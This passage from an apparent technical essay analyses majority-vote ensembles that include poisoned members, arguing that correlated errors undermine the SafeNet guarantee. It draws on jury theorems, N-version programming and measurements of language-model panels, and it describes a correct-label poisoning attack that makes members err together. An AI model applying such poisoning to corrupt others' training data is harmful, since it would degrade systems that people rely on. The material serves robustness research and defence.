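Their preferred method also counts each model's confidence, which gives a poisoned model another way to gain influence. Suppose two clean models each give the correct class a probability of 60% and the wrong class 40%, while a poisoned model gives the wrong class 100%. With equal weights, the wrong class wins by a total of 1.8 to 1.2. If each model cast one vote, the correct class would win by two votes to one.

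## What independent errors means

The remaining premise of the SafeNet theorem is that the clean members err independently. Independence is defined in terms of probabilities, but a trained classifier is usually deterministic, so it gives the same answer every time it receives the same scan of a 7. To judge the premise, we first have to specify what is random.

### Three readings of the probability

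One option is to treat the models as fixed and the input as random. Twenty hospitals have each trained one model, and an error rate of 10% means that a model gets a tenth of all inputs wrong. Two such models err independently if both are wrong on the same 1% of inputs, which is 10% of 10%.

Another option is to fix the input and treat the training as random. If many models were each trained on their own fresh sample of data, an error rate of 10% on one smudged 7 would mean that a tenth of the models misread it. Separately trained models are independent in this sense, because knowing how one model's training went doesn't help predict how another's went.

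The models and the inputs can also both be random. This reading suits owners who are planning an ensemble and don't know which models they will end up with or which inputs will arrive.

An argument can easily switch readings halfway through. Someone might take p = 10% from a test set, where the input varies, and then claim that the members are independent because different hospitals trained them, which only works for a fixed input. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, finds the same mistake in arguments about juries. For one fixed court case, judges who vote privately may well be independent, but nobody knows whether each is more likely right than wrong, because the evidence might be misleading. For example, an innocent defendant might confess to protect the real murderer. Finding out whether the evidence is misleading can be harder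 than reaching the verdict. For a case drawn at random, judges are usually right, but the misleading cases make them err together. Dietrich concludes that no notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's premises at once.

The SafeNet theorem holds under any of these readings, as long as p and independence use the same one. If the input is fixed, p must be at least the error rate on that input, which could be 80% for a hard image, far above what the tolerance condition allows. If the input is random, p can be the error rate from a test set, but the errors have to be independent across inputs. Chaudhari and colleagues state their result for new samples, and owners would normally estimate p from test data, so the guarantee needs independence across inputs.

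Fixing the input doesn't always make the members independent either. According to Dietrich, independence requires fixing every cause that affects more than one voter, down to the temperature of the courtroom. For classifiers, such causes include a shared base model, a public dataset that every owner uses, and a contractor that labels everyone's scans. If the contractor confused 7s with 1s this year, that affects all the models, even on a single fixed image. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* therefore replaces Condorcet's independence condition with a weaker one, that voters are independent given the decision problem, which includes all the common causes. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independence, and which one applies depends on how the voters influence one another and what evidence they share.

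### Hard inputs

Engineers faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee showed why working separately does not guarantee independent errors.

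They defined a function θ(x): of all the programmers who might have written the program, the proportion whose version would fail on input x. They called it the intensity of coincident errors, and later authors call it difficulty. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the idea as the first major breakthrough in modelling diversity. For an ensemble, θ(x) is the probability that a newly trained clean member misclassifies x. The error rates on Xu and colleagues' three photos of cars, which range from 0.12% to 97%, give a rough idea of how widely θ(x) can vary.

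Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². The tosses don't influence each other, but the first result gives some information about the condition, and therefore about the second coin.

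In general, two separately trained members are both wrong on an input of difficulty θ with probability θ². Over all inputs, the probability is the mean of θ², which exceeds the square of the mean of θ by the variance of θ. The errors are therefore independent across inputs only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. A low error rate does not make the errors independent if difficulty still varies.

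In the ensemble of 20 with four poisoned members, the vote fails on an input x when at least six of the 16 clean members misclassify it. If the members are trained separately, the probability of this is the binomial tail with θ(x) in place of p. The overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all inputs.

Suppose clean members err 2% of the time on easy inputs, which make up 90% of the total, and 82% of the time on the remaining hard inputs. The average error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%, the same as in the earlier examples. On an easy input, the probability that six or more clean members err is about four in ten million. On a hard input, about 13 of them err on average, and the vote almost always fails. The ensemble therefore fails on about 10% of inputs, roughly as often as a single clean member, whereas p = 10% and independence would give a failure rate of 0.33%.

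Much smaller differences in difficulty also matter. Suppose half the inputs are 1s, which clean members misread 5% of the time, and half are 7s, which they misread 15% of the time. Within each class, all images are equally hard. The members' average error rate is still 10%, but the ensemble's failure rate is 1.2%, more than three times the figure for independent errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes a version of Condorcet's theorem that handles this case by requiring independence only once the correct answer is fixed. That is enough when difficulty depends only on the class, but difficulty also varies within a class, since a smudged 7 is harder to read than a clear one.

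In one example from Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures, programs fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average. About 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. With five versions, majority voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence formula predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that the formula predicts. Voting is still well worth doing in this example, but it would be a mistake to rely on the independence formula when deciding how many versions to build.

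These results are averages over many possible training runs. A particular pair of models can err together less often than independent models would. For example, they are never wrong together if one misreads only slanted 7s and the other only faint ones. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads in two tosses, which doesn't show that a coin is biased. An owner who has already trained the models can measure how often they err together on test inputs instead of relying on these averages.

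Difficulty here also means difficulty for models trained this way, which may differ from difficulty for people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, grouped questions by how much human annotators disagreed about them and found that this disagreement explained little of the gap between a panel of language models and independent voters. Grouping inputs by how hard they look to people may therefore leave most of the dependence between errors.

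### Independent and uncorrelated errors

SafeNet's proof describes the clean members' errors as uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than the independence its theorem assumes. Zero correlation guarantees only that any two members are wrong together as often as independence would imply. Three or more members can still be wrong together more often than independence would imply, which matters because a vote fails when many members are wrong at once.

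Consider 16 clean members that behave as follows. On 64% of inputs exactly one of them errs, on 30% exactly two err, and on 6% exactly six err. Which members err is random each time. The average number of errors is

0.64 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.06 × 6 = 1.6,

so each member errs on 10% of inputs. To check the pairs, count how many pairs are wrong together. One error gives no such pair, two errors give one, and six errors give 15. The average is 0.30 × 1 + 0.06 × 15 = 1.2 pairs out of the 120 that 16 members can form. Any given pair is therefore wrong together on 1% of inputs, exactly as independence would imply.

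With four poisoned members, the vote fails whenever six clean members err. This happens on 6% of inputs, compared with 0.33% if errors were fully independent. The difference first shows up in groups of three, which are all wrong together on about 0.21% of inputs instead of 0.1%.

All the failures in this example are ties, but a tie-breaking rule would not remove the problem. If 60% of inputs have one member in error, 36% have two and 4% have seven, the members still have a 10% error rate and uncorrelated errors. The wrong side wins 11 to 9 on the 4% of inputs where seven members err.

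The 6% failure rate is within the 7.8% limit that SafeNet's formula gives for this ensemble, but only because the formula is loose. The tighter relative-entropy form gives a limit of 1.4%, which is too low. For larger ensembles, the limit from SafeNet's formula is too low as well. Suppose an ensemble has 100 members, 20 of them poisoned, and that exactly seven clean members err on 31.3% of inputs, exactly eight on 67.3% and exactly 30 on 1.4%. With these shares (before rounding), each of the 80 clean members again errs on 10% of inputs, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. The vote fails on 1.4% of inputs, but the formula gives a limit of about three in a million.

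These examples show that checking pairs can miss the rare inputs on which many members fail at once, though real classifiers are unlikely to err in exactly these patterns. The Chernoff bound multiplies the average factors of all the clean members, which requires independence in groups of every size. Testing only pairs, as the word "uncorrelated" in SafeNet's proof might suggest, therefore does not establish the theorem's premise. Pairwise correlations support only much weaker guarantees.

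### The floor set by shared causes

When errors are independent and the tolerance condition holds, the probability that the majority vote is wrong falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. If errors share a cause, that probability can level off above zero.

Let S stand for everything the clean members have in common on a given occasion, such as the difficulty of the input or a flaw in a shared base model. Given S, suppose that each clean member errs independently with probability θ(S). In a very large ensemble, the share of clean members that err is then almost exactly θ(S). If a share a of the whole ensemble is poisoned and always votes wrong, the total share of wrong votes is close to

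a + (1 − a)θ(S).

The vote fails if this is above one half, that is, if

θ(S) > (1 − 2a)/(2(1 − a)).

As the ensemble grows, the failure rate therefore approaches the probability that θ(S) exceeds this threshold (ignoring cases where the two are equal). Without an attacker, a is zero and the threshold is one half. Aksu (2026) proves this case in *Odds Law*, and Eckhardt and Lee had earlier found the same limit for software.

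The threshold equals the tolerance condition's limit on p, which is 37.5% when a fifth of the members are poisoned. But that condition restricts only the average error rate. Failures vanish in a large ensemble only if the error rate is below 37.5% under every shared cause that occurs with more than negligible probability.

Poisoning can therefore make a shared cause of error harmful when it otherwise would not be. If 40% of clean members misclassify an input, a large ensemble with no poisoned members still classifies it correctly, by 60% to 40%. If a fifth of the members are poisoned and all vote wrong, the wrong votes make up 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%, and the ensemble misclassifies the input.

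The table shows the effect of this on an ensemble whose clean members err 40% of the time on a fifth of inputs and 2.5% of the time on the rest, so their average error rate is again 10%.

| Members | Failure rate, no attacker | Failure rate, a fifth poisoned | A fifth poisoned, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9% | 13.4% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 14.3% | six in 100 billion |
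| 1,000 | nearly 0 | 18.6% | nearly 0 |
| Limit | 0 | 20% | 0 |

Adding members solves the problem when there is no attacker, but it makes the ensemble worse when a fifth of the members are poisoned, because a larger ensemble is more likely to get the hard inputs wrong. An operator who tested a 1,000-member ensemble without an attack would see an excellent result and no sign of this weakness.

The effect also appears when difficulty varies smoothly. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) describes an election in which a probability is first drawn at random from a range, and each voter then independently chooses the better candidate with that probability. If the range runs from 20% to 100%, each voter is right 60% of the time on average. Condorcet's theorem would imply near certainty for a large electorate, but the better candidate wins at most 62.5%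 of the time, however many people vote. If an attacker controlled a fifth of a very large electorate, the figure would drop to about 47%, because more than 62.5% of the honest voters would have to choose the better candidate for that candidate to win.

A cleverer way of counting honest votes would not help, as Häggström and colleagues point out: the majority is already the best guide to the better candidate in their example, and the problem is the quality of the information. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the floor for the best possible rule in a standard statistical model. Each member has a hidden score, which combines a component shared by all members with a private one, both following the bell-shaped normal distribution. A member errs when its score falls below a cutoff. If every member has accuracy α and the correlation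 between any two members' scores is λ, the error rate of an unlimited number of members approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√λ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For members that are 90% accurate with λ = 0.5, the error floor is 3.5%. Turkmen and colleagues do not consider poisoned members, but their model can accommodate the lower threshold. If a fifth of the members are poisoned, the floor for majority voting rises to 6.8%. With λ = 0.2, the same poisoning raises it from 0.2% to 1.3%. The proportional increase is larger when the members are less alike because the lower threshold then causes errors in many cases that honest voting would have decided correctly.

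To lower the floor on the failure rate, owners have to change how many members each input is hard for, for example by using different kinds of models or data. Adding more members of the same kind only brings the failure rate closer to the floor. However, shared causes don't always produce a floor. Aksu notes that, without an attacker, large ensembles still converge on the right answer if the shared cause never pushes the members past the threshold, and that correlation then only slows the convergence.

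### The effective number of votes

It is common to summarize dependence with a single number. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of the correlated voters at hand. If n voters have the same error rate and every pair of them has correlation ρ, it equals

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the equivalent number of independent voters from the variance of the vote share. For n independent voters, each correct with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. A correlation of ρ between each pair of voters multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing n by the same factor gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would have the same variance as that of the correlated voters.

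The effective number of votes is n when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. For any ρ above zero, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out for panels of language models that judge answers. With ρ = 0.1, for example, a thousand voters count as about ten independent ones.

For separately trained members, ρ is the variance of the difficulty θ divided by p(1 − p). In the example with difficulties of 2% and 82%, the variance is 0.0576 and p(1 − p) is 0.09, so ρ = 0.64. The 16 clean members are then equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, which is consistent with the earlier result that the ensemble did no better than a single clean member.

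*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives an exact ratio of variances for the raw errors only if all the voters' errors have the same variance. For right-or-wrong votes, this requires error rates that are similar or that mirror each other, such as 10% and 90%. The formula also requires every voter's errors to vary. A poisoned member that always votes wrong has no variation, so its correlation with other members is undefined. The effective number should therefore be calculated for the clean members only.

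The effective number of votes can't replace the number of members in the Chernoff formula, because it matches only the variance of the vote share, while the failure rate depends on how often many members err at once. The table compares two ensembles with the same average error rate (10%) and correlation (0.11), and therefore the same effective number of votes. A fifth of the members are poisoned in each.

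| Difficulty of the inputs | Effective votes of 16 clean members | Failure rate, 20 members | Failure rate, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on half of them, 20% on the other half | 6.0 | 4.1% | 0.01% |
| 8% on 25 in 26, 60% on the rest | 6.0 | 3.9% | 3.8% |

The two ensembles have the same effective number, and with 20 members they fail at similar rates. With 100 members, the second fails hundreds of times as often as the first because only the second has inputs above the 37.5% threshold.

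Substituting the effective number of clean votes into the formula can produce a false guarantee even when the correlation is tiny. With ρ = 0.01, a very large ensemble has almost 100 effective clean votes. For 100 independent clean members and 25 poisoned ones, SafeNet's formula gives a failure probability of at most about one in ten million. But suppose clean members err half the time on 0.56% of inputs and 9.8% of the time on the rest. The average error rate is 10% and the correlation is 0.01, yet a large ensemble with a fifth of its members poisoned fails on about 0.56% of inputs. Even in the uncorrelated examples, where all 80 clean members count as full votes, the vote fails on 1.4% of inputs, although the formula's limit is three in a million.

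Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure varies with the input. They therefore used the whole distribution of difficulty. Owners who can estimate this distribution can calculate the exact binomial tail at each level of difficulty and average the results, as in the examples above. The upper end of the distribution needs the most careful estimate, because a small share of inputs above the threshold can account for nearly all the failures.

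## How far real models are from independent errors

The same inputs can be hard for separately trained models, and several experiments measure how often such models fail together. SafeNet's results are the closest to the theorem's setting because its members train on separate owners' data. Chaudhari and colleagues report the accuracy of one owner's model and of the 20-model ensemble when no data is poisoned. The last two columns below are calculations that assume members err independently and each has the single model's accuracy.

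| Data | One model | Ensemble of 20 | 20 independent models | Three independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 77.3% | 81.4% | 99.3% | 86.9% |
| MNIST (digits) | 80.1% | 89.5% | 99.7% | 89.6% |

Voting among 20 models did worse on Adult than voting among three independent models would, and about as well on MNIST. Voting still helped, especially on MNIST, where it cut the error rate from 19.95% to 10.52%.

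These shortfalls are large enough to make a guarantee false. If four of the 20 members are poisoned and always vote wrong, the exact calculation for independent errors guarantees 86.7% accuracy on Adult and 91.9% on MNIST, given the accuracies above. The real ensembles fell below both figures even without an attacker. These results don't contradict SafeNet's formula, which guarantees only 44% and 58%. As with the clothing photos, though, that is only because the formula is loose, since its assumption of independent errors is false.

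Adult and MNIST are single collections that the researchers divided among imaginary owners. Their EMNIST handwriting data is more realistic, since each of the 100 models trains on one person's writing. A single model was right on 54.05% of test images and the ensemble on 79.19%. SafeNet picks the class with the most votes, even if it has less than half of them. If the models' errors were independent and scattered over several classes, the correct class would almost always get the most votes, so the ensemble is about 20 points below what independence would give. With independent errors, the correct class would win more than half the votes on only about 76% of images, but SafeNet doesn't require a majority.

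### Independently written programs

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the classic test of independence in software. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without communicating with each other. They ran every version on a million random inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

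Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 attempts at the same program. As in 1986, a version had to pass 200 trial inputs to enter the main test, and 48 did. At least two versions failed on 429 of the million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if errors were independent.

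Most of these joint failures came from one mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs.

Even so, voting helped. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three versions failed on 131. About 68% of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The drop in average failures overstates the benefit for a typical version, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures. Two correct versions always outvote it. The other 47 versions averaged 173 failures.

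Voting improves accuracy even when members' errors aren't independent, as long as the members in the majority are often right when another member is wrong. An accuracy guarantee requires much more, because it has to limit how often a majority of members are wrong at the same time.

The circle mistake is a real shared error that would become harmful only under poisoning. If all 48 versions voted, they would get those 419 inputs right by 30 votes to 18. If an attacker added 12 versions that always voted wrong, the vote would tie at 30 to 30, and the added versions would make up a fifth of the new total.

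### Panels of language models

Developers often use panels of language models to judge answers, on the theory that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones by the variance formula for correlated votes.

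All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Unanimous votes, which would receive the strongest certificate, were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

Some of this agreement may reflect the test itself, which treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, even though people often disagree about such sentences. But the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. On a separate task with fixed correct answers, the panel had 1.99 effective votes and reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with a predicted 99.5%. People aren't independent either, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

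A single correlation figure may not show which mistakes the members share. For example, a panel that reviews code can approve a bad program or reject a good one, and an attacker may care only about getting bad programs approved. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, therefore estimated dependence separately for good and bad cases. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, code and the truth of answers.

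For open models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones, but some pairs were much more strongly correlated on one kind of case than on the other. These correlations are between hidden scores inferred from the votes, so they aren't comparable with the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured between right-or-wrong answers.

When the correlation between models' hidden scores is 0.6, voting improves accuracy only a little. If clean models are each 80% accurate, the standard formula for the error floor puts the failure rate of majority voting in a very large ensemble at 13.9%. If a fifth of the ensemble is poisoned and always votes wrong, the failure rate under the same statistical model is 20.4%, slightly worse than the 20% for a single clean member.

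Li and Hai also tested whether measured dependence helps predict results on new cases. They estimated error rates and correlations from half the cases, then predicted the losses of various committees on the other half, weighting false approvals and false rejections differently. The model with correlations explained 96.7% of the variation in losses, and the one that assumed independence explained 84.0%. The assumption matters less when choosing how many approvals to require. Compared with a simple majority, the rule chosen under independence reduced losses by 12.9%, and the rule chosen with dependence included reduced them by 15.7%. Assuming independence can therefore lead to a fairly good voting rule even when it gives poor estimates of failure probabilities.

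With more than two possible answers, it also matters whether members make the same wrong choice. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one model missed may inflate this figure, since a single wrong answer would count as full agreement. Even so, agreement this common would remove most of the advantage that plurality rule has when wrong answers are spread across different options.

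The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would reach about 98%. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the models but less accurate than the best one, which scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which models were right.

These panels may overstate how correlated errors would be among models from separate data owners, because language models learn from much of the same public text, while hospitals train on their own patients' records. Flawed questions can also make models look more alike than they are. Manrique and colleagues found hard questions that depended on a document the models never received, and one with a self-contradictory answer option.

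In other ways the results look better than they would under attack. None of these panels had a poisoned member. An attacker might also search for inputs that all the models get wrong, but the researchers did not choose their test questions that way.

### Attempts to make members more different

Owners could try to reduce dependence by mixing models, programming languages or prompts. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, under three styles of prompt. They removed programs that failed basic tests, then formed voting groups from the rest.

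They measured what fraction of the improvement expected under independence each group achieved. For example, if single programs were fully correct 88% of the time and independent voting would raise that to 98%, a rise to 93% would count as half. The table shows the results for groups of three.

| What varies | Same for all three | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
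| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and varying the prompts made little difference. Groups of five achieved 44% of the possible gain overall, almost the same as groups of three. The least correlated pair of models did better, with 59% in groups of three and 69% in groups of five. But no combination beat the best single model, whose programs were right 98% of the time after the initial filter.

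Different failures can also have the same cause. On one problem about connected values in a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most failed because they looked at overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Members that share a weakness may therefore have few errors in common on a test set, and other inputs could expose the weakness in all of them at once.

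Ron and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages and tools in their experiment with the missile program. They looked at pairs of versions that both failed at least once. Among pairs from different coding agents, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent. Pairs in different languages also matched exactly 55% of the time, since a misunderstanding of the geometry can easily cause the same error in Python and Rust.

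Choosing models from different families seems to help somewhat, though the size of the effect varies. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models, from eight families, that answer questions about images. The correlation between their results averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across families. In Kohli's panel the difference was only 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the panel's seven families left the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel provided, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

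Bugaud also tried reducing each family's answers to one before the families voted. On one benchmark, the ordinary weighted vote was wrong on 2.5% of questions that the best model answered correctly, often because a large family outvoted the rest. Family voting got 26% of those missed questions right. But it did slightly worse on easier questions, and a refined version improved overall accuracy by only about half a point.

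Giving each family one vote could help an attacker, because a rule that corrects for honest clones can give more power to poisoned members that look unusual. Two of Bugaud's eight families had only one model each. If both of those models were poisoned, they would cast two of the eight family votes instead of two of 17 individual votes, before any weighting for accuracy.

Prompts are easier to vary than models, but the evidence that varying them helps is weak. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, ran one model eight times on each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. With a single prompt, the majority vote solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three different mixtures of prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38. Results from the single-prompt runs varied by more than these differences, so the mixtures showed no clear benefit or harm.

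Nitarach argues that prompts couldn't help because the attempts' errors were already negatively correlated. That argument fails because the correlation formula it uses gives −1/(N − 1) for any mix of right and wrong answers among N attempts, which is −0.14 for eight attempts.

Kohli changed the prompt for all nine judges at once. Rewording it or reordering the labels left the effective number of votes at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, lowering the number to 1.94.

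Repeated sampling from one model shows the difference between a fixed input and a random one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million estimates from 15 models of quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and averaged them on a logarithmic scale. For a fixed question, the samples behaved as if independent. But every sample included the model's typical error on that question, which averaging can't remove because all the samples share it.

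Using teams of 30 samples instead of a single sample reduced error by a median of only 1.7% across models. If the samples had been free of bias on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Raising the randomness of the samples changed the team's error by at most about 1%. After three rounds of debate, the answers within a team were much closer together, but the shared error was almost unchanged.

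Mixing five models of similar accuracy worked better, lowering error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. Again, no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models all tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Even after allowing for that tendency, their errors on the same questions remained strongly correlated.

It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, perhaps because stronger models avoid simple mistakes that weaker models share. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite earlier studies that found the opposite. Strong models make few errors, but those errors may occur on the same difficult inputs.

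None of these experiments changes the training data alone. Models from different companies differ in data, architecture and training method at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. SafeNet trains its members on separate data but doesn't compare their joint errors with those of similar models trained on shared data. A hospital group would need such a comparison to know how much more independent its separate records make the models' errors.

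### Correctly labeled examples that make members err together

An attacker may be able to make members' errors dependent without adding false labels. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study ensembles whose members train on subsamples of one dataset. The attacker sees n clean examples, drawn at random from the population, and adds any correctly labeled examples it chooses. These additions can make the majority vote less accurate on new inputs from the original population.

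The proof uses an imaginary task in which a factory makes many kinds of part, all of them sound. A member can learn the correct rule, "every part is sound", or a wrong rule that labels one group of d kinds faulty. By chance, the clean data contain no examples of some kinds, so a rule that labels only those kinds faulty still fits every clean example.

Without an attacker, different members could learn different wrong rules. One might reject kinds 3 and 8, another kinds 5 and 12, and the vote would usually cancel these mistakes. An attacker looks for a group of d kinds that is missing from the clean data and adds a special example that points to it. The example's label is correct, but every member that trains on it learns the same wrong rule. The majority then rejects all the parts in that group.

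In the first version of the proof, the training method responds to the special example in a contrived way. The second version uses a method that picks at random among all the rules that fit its data. The special example eliminates the wrong rules for every other group, leaving the correct rule and 1,000 nearly identical versions of one wrong rule, so a random choice is almost always wrong. The members' errors then coincide, even though each member followed a reasonable procedure on correctly labeled data.

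The special example has to be in the training data of more than half the members. If each member trains on at least s examples and there are n clean examples, about 2n/s copies are enough to achieve this with a fixed positive probability. With 10,000 clean examples and random subsamples of 1,000, that means 20 copies, and about 88% of the members would train on at least one. If the subsamples are a fixed fraction of the dataset, the number of copies needed does not grow with the dataset.

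The attack can do only limited damage in this setting. The best methods for clean data have an error rate proportional to d/n, where d now measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. The attack can raise the voting methods' error rate to the order of (d/n) log(n/d). With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the logarithm is about 7, so the error rate would be about seven times as high if the constants were equal.

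A single model that fits all the data keeps an error rate of that order no matter how many correctly labeled examples the attacker adds, because any model that fits the combined data also fits the clean part, and so the usual guarantee for clean data still applies. The voting methods lose their advantage over a single model because their proofs assume that members trained on different subsamples make different mistakes.

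The result is consistent with SafeNet's theorem. If every member that trains on an added example counts as poisoned, the attacker has poisoned more than half the ensemble, and the theorem gives no guarantee. But owners might inspect the labels, find no errors and count all those members as clean. They would then estimate t as zero, even though the attacker had made a majority fail together.

Separate data owners and disjoint splitting limit how many members correctly labeled poisoned examples can reach, just as they do for mislabeled ones. But if all the owners add records from the same public collection, a few correctly labeled poisoned examples in that collection could reach every member.

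## Guarantees that do not assume independence

Because real members tend to err together, operators can't rely on a guarantee that assumes independent errors. Of the guarantees that assume less, some still use the error rate p, while others use counts of actual votes and don't need p. The main example is again an ensemble of 20 with four poisoned members and p = 0.1, which fails if six of the 16 clean members err.

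### Errors that combine in any way

Suppose the owners know only that each clean member errs on at most a share p of inputs. Markov's inequality, the starting point for the Chernoff bound, still applies. It limits the failure rate to the expected number of clean errors divided by the number that causes a failure:

P(failure) ≤ (m − t)p/(m/2 − t).

In the example this is 1.6/6, or 26.7%, so the vote is right on at least 73.3% of inputs.

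This limit cannot be lowered without another assumption, because errors can follow a pattern that reaches it. Suppose that on 26.7% of inputs, exactly six clean members, chosen at random for each input, are wrong, and that no clean member is wrong on the rest. Each clean member is then wrong on 26.7% × 6/16 = 10% of inputs, as required, and the ensemble fails on the full 26.7%.

*Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) proves the equivalent result for ensembles without poisoned members. If an odd number m of classifiers have an average error rate p below one half, their majority vote can be wrong on up to a fraction 2p(1 − 1/(m + 1)) of inputs. For three classifiers with 10% error rates, this bound is 15%, and it is reached when each pair errs together on a separate 5% of inputs. In a large ensemble without poisoned members, the majority's error rate can therefore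 be almost twice the average member's. If a fifth of the members are poisoned, the worst case is 2.67 times p, and if 40% are poisoned, it is six times p.

Bax compares voting with picking one classifier at random for each input. Random picking has an error rate of p when no member is poisoned, but an attacker makes it less attractive. In the ensemble of 20, it selects a poisoned member a fifth of the time and is wrong on up to 28% of inputs, slightly more than the worst case for voting.

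Markov's limit is below 100% exactly when the tolerance condition holds, but it doesn't improve as the ensemble grows. With 200 members, 40 of them poisoned, it is still 26.7%. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy with a fifth of the members poisoned would require clean members that err on at most 3.75% of inputs, regardless of ensemble size.

Close to the tolerance limit, this simple bound can guarantee higher accuracy than the Chernoff formulas. For the ten owners with clothing photos, with two owners poisoned and p = 28.32%, it guarantees 24% accuracy. SafeNet's formula guarantees about 10% and the relative-entropy form 15%, although both assume independence.

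### What pairwise correlations add

Owners can measure how often pairs of members err together. With that information they can use Cantelli's inequality, a standard result that depends only on the mean and variance of the number of clean errors. If the mean is μ', the variance is σ² and a failure takes k clean errors, then

P(X ≥ k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (k − μ')²).

If the errors in the example are pairwise uncorrelated, the variance is 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.44, and the limit is 1.44/(1.44 + 4.4²), or 6.9%.

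The proof applies Markov's inequality to the square of (E − 1.6 + 0.33), where E is the number of clean errors on an input and 1.6 is its mean. This square averages 1.44 + 0.33², or about 1.55. When six or more clean members err, it is at least (4.4 + 0.33)², or about 22.4, so this can happen on at most 1.55/22.4, or 6.9%, of inputs. Adding 0.33 gives the lowest limit in this example.

The result is lower than the 7.8% from SafeNet's formula, which assumes much more, and is close to the best possible bound, 6%. The quantity (X − 1)(X − 2) is never negative when X is a whole number. It averages 1.2 in this example and is at least 20 when X is six or more, so the failure rate can't exceed 1.2/20, or 6%. The earlier example of uncorrelated errors, in which six members err together on 6% of inputs, reaches that limit.

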